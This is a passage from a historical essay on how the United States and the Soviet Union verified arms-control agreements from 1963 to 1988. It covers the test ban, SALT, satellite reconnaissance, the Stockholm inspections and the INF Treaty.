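The Western powers had offered a narrower agreement in August 1962, banning tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect most of these tests on its own, so the treaty would not need inspectors. Moscow rejected the offer because it allowed underground tests to continue. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept such a treaty, and he no longer insisted on a moratorium on underground tests.

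Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban first. Khrushchev told him on 15 July that the Soviet Union would not accept a single inspection. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman replied, according to his *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, that someone could stay in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev said the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away. Harriman also proposed that scientists from both sides discuss how to identify underground tests, but Khrushchev saw no need for this if the treaty did not cover such tests.

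Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It had no verification provisions. In Coe and Vaynman's terms it was a closed deal, one that the parties check only by unilateral monitoring. An open deal would have allowed inspections or other cooperative monitoring.

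The dispute over inspections was the immediate reason the limited treaty left out underground tests, but agreeing on the number of inspections might not have been enough to include them. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate and wanted more, and a complete ban seemed unlikely to get even that. The weapons laboratories also wanted to keep testing. McCone noted in February that scientists at the Livermore laboratory needed six or eight tests to turn a new fusion device into even a limited weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground testing programme one of their conditions for supporting the limited treaty. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

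The American estimates that had made inspections seem necessary were far too pessimistic. Romney had predicted that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that the number was roughly zero. Explosions at the main Soviet test site also produced much stronger signals than the Nevada formula implied. Later measurements there gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so a magnitude of 4.75 meant about 2.5 kilotons instead of 19. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, without the worldwide network that the experts had recommended.

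By then both countries had moved their testing underground. Over the three decades after the talks failed, the nuclear powers together carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

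## Treaties verified from space, 1964–1979

On 21 January 1964, four months after the Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of American and Soviet strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. The plan required inspections and was never adopted. In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the two countries agreed to stop adding missile launchers. They relied mainly on satellites to check compliance.

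### The freeze of 1964

American officials spent the first half of 1964 arguing about how to verify a freeze. They met in the Committee of Principals, which included the secretaries of state and defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the heads of the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency was more willing than the CIA or the Pentagon to rely on unilateral monitoring, according to *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a history its staff began in 1968.

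The CIA's *Dear Bill* (1964) is a letter from its director, John McCone, to William Foster, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McCone warned that intelligence about a hidden factory could go out of date before inspectors arrived, and that using it to justify a visit could expose its source. He wanted inspectors to make enough visits to undeclared sites to guard against both dangers.

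According to the US State Department's *Summary of Actions*, the principals approved a paper on verification in June that left four questions open: how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and testing, which missile defences to include, and whether spot inspections also needed aerial surveillance. They agreed to keep guidance systems and re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, off the list of controlled parts. Coe and Vaynman quote an American paper of that year which warned that inspections of re-entry vehicles could reveal sensitive information about American warheads. They also cite the journalist John Newhouse, who heard from a senior American official that inspecting each other's stocks was no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow.

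In March Khrushchev sent Johnson a message that did not respond to Johnson's suggestion that inspectors might visit closed nuclear plants. When an American official pointed this out, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, said he had no further instructions. He remarked that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament", according to the US State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. The American delegation presented its verification plan in Geneva in August. The plan did not require inspectors to count existing weapons, a requirement that had been an obstacle in earlier talks, but the Soviet side still considered it too intrusive. Semyon Tsarapkin hinted privately that something might be possible without inspections, though he made no offer.

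Another reason for Moscow to refuse was that the United States had several times as many ICBMs, and a freeze would have preserved that lead. In 1965 the agency proposed adding reductions to the freeze. Cutting by equal percentages would have required the Soviet Union to declare its forces first and admit that it was behind. The agency therefore suggested that each side destroy about 700 launchers and aircraft without declaring a starting total. The Joint Chiefs objected that Moscow could meet its share with obsolete and short-range weapons while the United States gave up half its Minuteman missiles. The principals took no action.

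The two countries tried one limit without verification. In April 1964 both announced cuts in their production of nuclear material for weapons. According to the agency's history, it is doubtful that the Soviet Union kept its promise to stop building two large plutonium reactors. Later that year, American officials hesitated before renewing their proposal to end production altogether because they were uncertain about the Soviet cuts.

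### From missiles to launchers

Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the difference between the freeze and SALT I, because unilateral monitoring had become good enough for a closed deal. Their appendix puts fifteen years between the freeze and SALT I because it misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II. According to the US Defense Department's official history, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972, so the gap was eight years. Corona had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so the arrival of satellites cannot explain the change by itself.

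The satellites had improved, however. From 1963 the United States used a second type that photographed selected sites in much finer detail. By 1972 the Soviet Union also had more ICBM launchers than the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. American officials had begun to design limits around what satellites could photograph.

Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not reliably count missiles. Building a silo took months and required roads, fences and heavy machinery. The silo could not be moved, so if cloud hid the site one month, a later satellite could photograph it. A finished missile could be stored in any large shed. The freeze proposals had concentrated on missiles, while SALT I limited silos and the launch tubes on submarines. It did not count spare missiles, but a spare without a launcher would have been of little use in the first hours of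 a war.

The change took several years. At the end of 1964 the agency suggested a two-year halt to building new sites for land-based ICBMs and missile defences, checked by "national means". The proposal left out missiles at sea, partly because they were harder to verify. In January 1967 Johnson proposed to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, a balance "verifiable to the maximum extent possible by our national means". That October Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that relying on unilateral monitoring would avoid the inspection problem.

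In 1968 the Joint Chiefs still wanted any agreement to preserve American superiority and to include more than unilateral monitoring. In August senior officials nevertheless approved a freeze on land-based launchers and missile submarines. Their negotiators would first press for additional checks, such as visits to submarine shipyards, but could settle for unilateral monitoring. Foster and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Johnson that the United States would detect any serious violation in time to respond. This standard was lower than catching every violation, but it was reasonable for a country with more than a thousand ICBMs, since a few hidden Soviet launchers would have made little difference.

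The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that month delayed the talks until November 1969. Perry writes that the Soviet Union ruled out on-site inspection in 1970, and the United States stopped pressing for it.

SALT I produced two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each site. The five-year Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 and capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

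Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. By 1970 the United States was deploying multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The American delegation offered to ban MIRVs, but only with on-site inspection. According to SIPRI, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept that condition. The Soviet side proposed banning the production of MIRVs but allowing testing, although production was the hardest part for outsiders to observe.

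An American who took part in the talks told WGBH that a ban on testing MIRVs would have been the real means of verification, because missile flights are visible from far away. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs, so it could not have deployed them with any confidence. Senior Soviet officials later told him they thought their government would have agreed. This is weak evidence of what Moscow would have done, and a ban would have left the United States with a proven weapon that the Soviet Union lacked. But the account shows that Washington had an alternative to inspection that it did not fully explore. Both countries later added thousands of warheads without breaking the limits on launchers.

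### How Moscow came to accept satellites

The Soviet Union at first wanted to outlaw the satellites on which these agreements depended. In June 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare that using satellites to gather intelligence was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. By then its own reconnaissance satellites had begun to return photographs. It dropped the demand in the autumn of 1963, and the declaration on outer space that the General Assembly adopted that December did not mention reconnaissance.

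Khrushchev had already taken a more relaxed view in private. In July 1963 he discussed satellite photography with Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, and accepted it in both accounts of the meeting. Perry, relying on later American publications, writes that Khrushchev suggested satellites as a substitute for inspections under a test ban. According to the agency's history, which draws on government files, he was discussing observation posts against surprise attack and noted that each side could now photograph the other from space. The second account is more plausible, since satellite photographs could not have identified an underground test.

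Soviet leaders probably changed their minds because they wanted to keep their own satellites. They could read about American forces, but photographs gave them exact locations and a regular check on what they read. China, by then a hostile neighbour, published very little. The Soviet Union also had no good way to stop American satellites short of attacking them.

In SALT I the two governments went further and protected each other's satellites, which both agreements covered with the phrase "national technical means of verification" without mentioning them. According to Perry, the word "technical" came from the Soviet side. Three short, almost identical paragraphs in each agreement set out the rules.

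The first paragraph let each party use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". This covered satellites, because by 1972 most governments accepted that a satellite could pass over any country. Perry reports that Soviet negotiators informally gave the U-2 as an example of espionage. They did not say whether they objected to flights through their airspace or to how detailed the pictures were, and the Americans chose not to ask.

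The second paragraph prohibited interference with means that met this condition. For example, a party could not blind or shoot down the other's satellites. But a government could declare a particular device unlawful and then claim the right to interfere with it.

The third paragraph banned "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". A party could still camouflage things that the agreements did not limit. It could also continue its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, so covered shipyards could stay covered. This exception later caused disputes, because each government could describe a suspicious cover as normal practice.

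Perry identified three assumptions behind these arrangements: American satellites would produce conclusive evidence of a violation, the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough for it to become dangerous, and Soviet leaders believed both and so would not cheat. The Soviet leaders' belief mattered most, because a government that expected to be caught had little reason to cheat, even if the satellites were less capable than it thought.

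The US government did not publicly confirm that it photographed other countries from space until President Jimmy Carter said so in October 1978, six years after the treaty that protected the satellites.

### American figures for Soviet forces

During SALT I the Soviet delegation did not supply figures for its own forces. It wanted to agree on principles before discussing numbers, so the negotiators worked from American estimates and used American names for Soviet missiles. The Interim Agreement stopped construction of new ICBM launchers without giving either side's total, and the figure of 1,618 Soviet launchers came from the United States.

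A well-known story suggests that secrecy also divided the Soviet delegation. In one session its head, Vladimir Semyonov, confused the sizes of the American Minuteman and the Soviet SS-9, which was roughly five times as heavy. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, interrupted to correct him. According to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, Ogarkov then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet weapons in such detail, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

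The quotation is probably a paraphrase, because the story comes from the American side and Newhouse worded the request differently in *Cold Dawn*, his earlier history of SALT, published in 1973. A former Soviet official supports the substance of the story in a transcript held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The official says that no Soviet diplomat, not even the top ambassadors, knew the country's military doctrine beyond the claim that it was defensive. Semyonov may therefore have learned some facts about his own country's missiles from the Americans.

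In the SALT II talks, the United States insisted that both sides state how many strategic weapons they had, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed. SIPRI reports that when Semyonov handed over the data, he told his American counterpart that he had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history", and added that this might not be a bad thing. The remark comes from American accounts, so its wording is uncertain, but the exchange itself is a matter of record. The two governments signed a memorandum that included these figures on 18 June 1979, the day they signed SALT II.

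| Strategic weapons declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

American intelligence had already worked out most of what the Soviet figures contained, but providing them committed the Soviet government to a starting total. If satellites later found 1,450 ICBM launchers, Moscow could not claim that the Americans had started from the wrong number. SALT II would also have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250 launchers or bombers to reach a common ceiling of 2,250, and both sides needed to know the total from which those reductions would start.

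### The troop count in Vienna

A declaration was much less useful where satellites could not check it. In October 1973 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in central Europe. The West proposed a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. In June 1976 the Warsaw Pact delegations reported having 805,000 ground troops, the first total they had presented for their own side. Western intelligence estimated the number at about 962,000.

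The Eastern and Western counts of Warsaw Pact troops differed by about 157,000, which changed how many the Pact would have to withdraw. NATO had about 791,000 ground troops in the area and would have had to withdraw 91,000. The Warsaw Pact would have withdrawn a similar number, 105,000, by the Eastern count, but 262,000 by the Western count, nearly three times as many as NATO. The West wanted to agree on the starting figures before any reductions, and the East accused it of inventing a discrepancy to block a treaty.

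The two sides may have been counting different people. Eastern armies used soldiers for construction and other work that civilians did in the West, and the alliances disagreed about which of these soldiers to count. The West asked for figures by type of unit to find the source of the difference, but the East provided only some of them. Either side could also have been wrong or dishonest.

Satellites could photograph barracks and tanks but could not show how many soldiers belonged to a division, or whether it was at full strength. Not knowing this had led Western analysts to overestimate Soviet forces in the 1950s. NATO's figures were easier to check because its members published their troop numbers and their parliaments debated them. The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without an agreement.

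### What Moscow could learn without inspectors

Newhouse thought the Soviet Union needed inspection less than the United States did. In a passage Perry quotes, he wrote of the Soviets, "Their advantage is that of a closed society competing against an open society." He accepted that Soviet leaders genuinely disliked inspection. But they also had little to gain from it, because the United States concealed so little, as the CIA had observed in 1951.

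Perry added that American cheating would be hard to hide. He thought it very unlikely that the United States could secretly develop an intercontinental cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft, from a type with a permitted range of 2,500 kilometres. Except for some intelligence programmes, the country seemed to him unable to build or deploy weapons on a large scale without "great public clamor". A secret force of missiles would have needed money from Congress, where opponents of the programme would have had reason to expose it.

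According to SIPRI, Soviet analysts could still learn far more from American publications than Americans could from Soviet ones. In 1964 Adrian Fisher, the arms control agency's deputy director, complained that the published Soviet military budget consisted of "sixteen words and one sum". The difference mattered most for what satellites could not show. Soviet officials could learn from public sources that the United States planned 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, while American analysts had to infer the number of warheads on a Soviet missile from its test flights.

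The Soviet Union could not learn everything it wanted to know from what Americans published. SIPRI warns that much of this material was inaccurate, speculative or political, and the U-2, Corona and the unannounced nuclear tests had shown that Washington could keep large secrets. The Soviet Union sometimes wanted inspectors. In 1964 it offered to let them visit declared missiles at launch sites as part of a plan for general disarmament. Coe and Vaynman presume that it wanted to be able to catch American cheating. In the SALT II talks, Soviet negotiators worried about cruise missiles because nobody can tell from outside whether one carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

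SIPRI considers the difference in who had to be convinced of the other side's compliance more important than the supply of information. In Moscow it was a few leaders with access to secret intelligence. In Washington two thirds of the Senate had to approve a treaty, and opponents could take their doubts to the newspapers. The openness that reassured Moscow about American compliance therefore also made Washington harder to satisfy, which helps to explain why American negotiators sometimes asked for more verification than their own experts thought necessary.

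### Complaints about compliance

The SALT I agreements created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. Each side brought complaints, which Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, described to the Senate in February 1978.

The United States raised its first major complaint in 1973, when satellites found new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. American officials suspected they were extra launchers. The Soviets replied that they were underground control centres, and by 1977 the Americans had seen enough to accept this. In 1974 the United States also complained that the Soviet Union was concealing more of its weapons activity, but the following year it found that the concealment had stopped increasing.

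The most bitter dispute was over the size of Soviet missiles. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light ICBMs to hold heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation issued its own definition in 1972, which the Soviet delegation declined to accept. The Soviet Union then began replacing its SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19. In March 1975 Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of the agreements, called the Soviet changes a clear violation. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger replied that they violated an American interpretation of an American statement, and added, "I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

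Schlesinger was right about the law. Perry thinks the Soviet Union had probably prepared its new missiles before the talks ended, so its negotiators had good reason to refuse the definition. Satellites had shown the Americans that the missiles were bigger, but the agreement did not prohibit the increase.

In one case the Soviet Union admitted a breach before the Americans raised it. It had to dismantle old ICBM launchers as it put new missile submarines to sea, and by early 1976 it had fallen behind on 41 launchers. Soviet officials agreed to send no more such submarines on sea trials until the dismantling was finished.

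The main Soviet complaint concerned covers over American missile silos. From 1973 the US Air Force put prefabricated shelters over Minuteman silos that crews were modernising. Soviet officials called the shelters deliberate concealment. The Americans answered that the shelters protected men and equipment from the weather, and that crews had used similar ones when they built the silos in the 1960s.

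The Soviet Union had a fair case. The number of Minuteman missiles was public, but the agreement also limited how far either side could enlarge a silo, and satellites could not measure a silo under a shelter. Soviet officials had a treaty right to check for themselves rather than rely on American budget documents. If the Soviet Union had covered its own silos, Jackson would have objected. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, and SALT II later banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

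Soviet officials also asked whether a new American radar on Shemya Island, in Alaska, was part of a missile defence, and whether the United States could bring abandoned Atlas and Titan launch sites back into use. In 1975 they complained that the American press was reporting on the commission's private discussions. A free press helped Moscow monitor American compliance, but it also published accusations against the Soviet Union that Moscow preferred to settle in private.

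Vance concluded that every Soviet activity the United States had questioned had either stopped or turned out to have an acceptable explanation. Two months earlier, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary when SALT I was signed, had said in *Reader's Digest* that the Russians were cheating. Both men were also arguing about SALT II. Vance wanted the Senate to approve the new treaty, and Laird distrusted the Soviet Union's record. The complaints they discussed mostly concerned unclear wording and ambiguous photographs, and none involved a hidden missile force.

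### Weapons that satellites could not count

SALT II extended the method to weapons that were harder to verify. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. If either country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule relied on test flights, which both countries could observe. It could overstate a country's forces, but a government could not evade it by claiming that some of its missiles carried only one warhead.

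SALT II also restricted the encryption of telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends about its performance during a test. Each side could encode its signals unless doing so impeded verification. In early 1979 the United States lost the listening posts in Iran from which it had monitored Soviet tests, and several senators doubted that it could enforce the treaty without them. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

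Perry had warned in 1977 that satellites would be unable to verify limits on newer weapons. By one published estimate, adding 15 or 20 centimetres of fuselage for extra fuel could double a cruise missile's range. Mobile missiles travelled on ordinary roads or railways, and the Soviet Union was beginning to deploy one, the SS-20, against Europe and Asia. Perry thought satellites might confirm a complete ban on mobile ICBMs, because a single sighting would prove a violation, but could hardly check a numerical limit. He suggested reviving aerial inspection, since aircraft could change their routes and arrive at short notice. He wrote that the two countries might have to give up "some treasured elements of secrecy" if they wanted to limit such weapons.

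## Soviet acceptance of inspection and American second thoughts, 1983–1992

By the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, one of the mobile missiles Perry had expected satellites would be unable to count. A large truck carried and launched each missile, which could deliver three warheads up to 5,000 kilometres, far enough to hit any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to place American Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from 1983 unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed that both countries give up such missiles altogether. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Negotiations resumed in March 1985.

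### Why satellites could not count mobile missiles

Analysts could photograph a silo repeatedly in the same place, but a missile launcher on a truck could move. If photographs showed a launcher in one forest on Monday and in another on Thursday, the Soviet Union might have had two launchers or one that had moved, and a third might have been in a shed all week. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in a 1987 speech cited by Coe and Vaynman that crews could move mobile launchers often and at night, and could hide them far more easily than silos.

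American intelligence agencies badly underestimated the number of Soviet launchers for another mobile missile, which had a shorter range. They had estimated between 10 and 30, but Moscow listed 82 when it declared its forces in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door*.

A complete ban would have been easier to check than a numerical limit, as Perry had argued for mobile ICBMs. But the Soviet Union also built the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the proposed treaty would permit and that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. Workers assembled both missiles at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Both left the factory by rail in sealed canisters, so a satellite photograph could not show which missile was inside.

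### Inspections at any time and place

American officials wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice, even if the host government objected. Coe and Vaynman write that the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related facilities in the first round of INF talks. According to two former Soviet officials they cite, Moscow believed inspectors would use such visits to study the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons.

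In 1984, while drafting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, American agencies disagreed about whether the United States could accept on its own territory the inspections it would ask of others. Satellites could not verify the ban because, as Vice President George Bush told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chemical weapons look almost identical to ordinary ones except on close inspection. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted inspectors to have unimpeded access to every military or government-owned facility. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that a foreign government could enter a secret American site simply by lodging a complaint. They thought the United States should not "table proposals it cannot itself accept".

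Reagan sided with the Office of the Secretary of Defense. In the White House's *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*, a secret directive of April 1984, he approved "anywhere-anytime" inspection of all facilities that the military or the government owned or controlled. He also ordered officials to find ways to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons. The government therefore made the offer before it knew how it would protect those sites if Moscow accepted.

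The words "owned or controlled" caused a separate dispute because the Soviet state owned every chemical plant in the country, while private companies owned most American ones. Soviet delegates complained that the American draft would open their whole chemical industry to inspection but exempt most of America's. In 1986 the United States agreed to cover private plants as well. Some allies also disliked the proposal. Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, told his French counterpart privately that even Britain could not accept it.

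The Foreign Service Journal (2012), a magazine for American diplomats, said that substantial parts of the Reagan administration had wanted no INF agreement and so had argued for deliberately unrealistic inspections. This was probably true of some officials. The 1984 directive suggests that Reagan was not one of them, since he would not have needed protective measures if he had expected no inspectors to come.

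### The Politburo argument of August 1986

The Soviet Union first accepted compulsory inspection on its territory in talks about conventional forces. From January 1984, the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania met in Stockholm to negotiate measures against surprise attack. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By the summer of 1986, inspection was one of the main issues still unresolved.

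The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed inspections that August. Coe and Vaynman's account of the meeting relies on a 2015 history by Robert Service. Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, argued that inspections would give the Soviet Union important information about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him.

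Grinevsky then told the conference that Moscow could accept on-site inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* reported the announcement as a breakthrough. Akhromeyev travelled to Stockholm at the end of the month and publicly defended the decision he had opposed.

The Stockholm agreement of September 1986 required states to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four people within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. A state could keep inspectors out of sensitive places and did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet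 exercise near Minsk.

The Stockholm agreement covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, so it opened the most populated part of the Soviet Union but no American territory. Soviet inspectors could visit American troops only at their bases and exercises in Europe. This gave the Soviet Union some of the access to American bases abroad that it had repeatedly demanded in the 1950s.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman conclude that Soviet leaders had come to believe the generals were resisting inspection to hide incompetence, and that this did little to protect the country. This is plausible, but a disorganised army is also a military weakness, and Khrushchev had hidden such weaknesses for fear of attack. By 1986, however, the Soviet Union had around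 ten thousand strategic warheads, many of them in submarines or on mobile launchers, so foreigners who found its divisions in disorder could not have concluded that it was safe to attack.

Gorbachev also had political reasons to expose the armed forces. Secrecy had long given the General Staff power over civilian officials, as General Ogarkov's interruption in the SALT talks had shown. Foreign inspections also required the military to account for itself to civilians in Moscow. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) describes how Gorbachev had tightened party control over the armed forces since his first hours in office, when he excluded senior officers from his predecessor's funeral. In May 1987 Soviet air defences failed to stop a young West German from landing a small Cessna on Red Square. The party used the embarrassment to criticise the military sharply, and Gorbachev replaced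 the defence minister. These events came too late to explain the Stockholm agreement, but they left the generals less able to resist the inspections Gorbachev offered that year.

### Soviet offers and the American retreat

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, recalled that Reagan and Gorbachev had tried to outdo each other on verification at their October 1986 meeting in Reykjavik, and that Gorbachev had pounded the table. A few months later Shultz was less comfortable with the subject. Verification was easy to talk about, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987), "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter".

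On 12 March 1987 the United States presented its plan for verifying an INF treaty. Each side would station about 200 people at between six and fourteen of the other's missile facilities. Each could also demand to visit any suspect facility, and the host would have no right to refuse. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, an official said that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to enter CIA headquarters. The Americans would then ask to enter KGB headquarters, and he expected that neither side would want to start such an exchange.

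The Soviet Union tabled a draft treaty with on-site inspections on 23 April. Yuli Vorontsov, the head of its delegation, pointed out that the Americans wanted to place inspectors at the gates of missile factories, while his government proposed to let them inside. Coe and Vaynman think some of these offers were probably bluffs. But the papers of Vitaly Kataev, an adviser who organised the main Soviet committee on arms control, show that officials were already considering factory inspections when they prepared for Reykjavik.

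The Soviet offers caused alarm in Washington. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it, according to Time. One Pentagon official said the idea of Soviet inspectors in a Martin Marietta missile plant had driven his colleagues "up the wall". Critics called the plan "Fruit Loops" because it might have allowed Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections, Coe and Vaynman report.

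In late August American negotiators cut back their demand for challenge inspections to only a few facilities. The White House explained that since Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide, there would be no legal factories or launch sites left to inspect. A complete ban did make verification easier, but it did not help inspectors find missiles hidden at undeclared sites, which was the purpose of challenge inspections. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that the new proposal did not guarantee against Soviet cheating.

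Michael Krepon, a verification expert at the Carnegie Endowment, saw little point in searching for hidden weapons. He said that inspectors could open many secret doors without being sure they had found everything, and that Soviet inspectors would be opening American doors too.

### What Soviet inspectors might learn

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense generally hostile to arms control, thought inspections would still favour the United States because it was the more open society. William Harris of the RAND Corporation expected Soviet inspectors to collect more information than American ones, but thought it would be no more useful to Moscow than the Americans' information would be to Washington.

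Other experts disagreed because, like the CIA in 1951, they thought inspectors could learn too much about American technology. Officials worried about exposing stealth technology, which makes aircraft and missiles hard for radar to detect, and the radars that guide weapons to their targets, as well as ordinary manufacturing methods and factory layouts. A Soviet defector had described how visitors to American aircraft plants picked up metal filings on adhesive shoe soles so that Soviet laboratories could analyse the alloys. The Soviet side took precautions as well. Before foreign visitors came to its chemical weapons site at Shikhany, workers painted the walls and brushed over the ground, which an American official thought was meant to prevent sampling.

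American and Soviet inspectors had different things to look for. A senior Pentagon official said that Soviet inspectors would not need to search for violations, because a TASS correspondent could learn about them at congressional hearings. He expected the inspectors to look for secret weapons programmes instead. American inspectors needed to check the missiles, though they would also note power lines, radars and the number of KGB guards.

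Private ownership made American factories harder to open to inspectors. Companies built most American missiles, and the government could not simply order them to admit foreign officials, as a Soviet ministry could order its own plants. Senator Dale Bumpers said Congress would have to pass new legislation before Soviet inspectors could enter private facilities, although Pentagon officials doubted that a new law was needed. One affected site was a large General Dynamics complex in San Diego, where only a few buildings had anything to do with launchers for the banned cruise missiles.

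Negotiators did not settle the question of factory inspections until the last minutes of talks on 24 November 1987. The United States offered to let Soviet inspectors monitor a plant connected with the Pershing II and visit the one that made cruise missile launchers, in return for comparable rights in the Soviet Union. According to a senior American official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987), the Soviet negotiators had thought the offer was a bluff and gave in when they saw it was not. Inspectors from both sides would check only what left the factory gates and would not see the production lines.

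### How the INF inspections worked

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the parties three years to destroy them. The treaty was an open deal in Coe and Vaynman's terms, but it limited where inspectors could go and what they could see.

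Each side began by declaring how many missiles and launchers it had and where it kept them. The declarations included the coordinates of bases, technical data and photographs, and the parties published them with the treaty. In the summer of 1988, inspectors made baseline visits to the declared sites and compared what they found with the declarations. By mid-August, American teams had made 108 inspections in the Soviet Union and its allies' territory, while Soviet teams had checked 26 of the 31 sites on the American side.

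Inspectors then watched the host destroy its missiles by explosion, burning, crushing or, in some cases, launching. When work on the banned missiles ended at a base or factory, the other side could make a closeout inspection to confirm that nothing was left. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including all 654 SS-20s, and the United States destroyed 846. Many of these missiles were in allied countries, so the two governments needed those countries' consent, as *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out.

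Each side could also inspect declared and formerly declared sites at short notice to check that banned missiles had not returned. It could make 20 of these inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. The inspection team flew to an agreed airport and named the site only after landing. The host then had nine hours to take the team there. Inspectors could not ask to visit undeclared sites, so both sides still relied on satellites and other intelligence to find hidden missiles.

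The treaty made satellites more useful at bases for the SS-25, a missile the Soviet Union kept in garages with sliding roofs. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the garages at a chosen base and bring the launchers outside for satellites to photograph. The Soviets had six hours to comply, too little time to move many missiles in or out.

The first short-notice visit to the San Diego plant showed how a host could protect secrets during an inspection. The Defense Department telephoned General Dynamics at 3:30 a.m. on 3 July 1988 to give it four hours' notice. The company covered its most secret projects with tarpaulins. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Snap-Check Defense Plant*, the Soviet inspectors could lift the covers just long enough to see that no launcher or other large part was underneath. They learned that the company had something to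 hide and roughly how big it was, but little about what it was.

The table shows how many inspections the two sides had made by June 1994, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). The Pentagon had created the agency for this work. The figures leave out the permanent teams at the factory gates.

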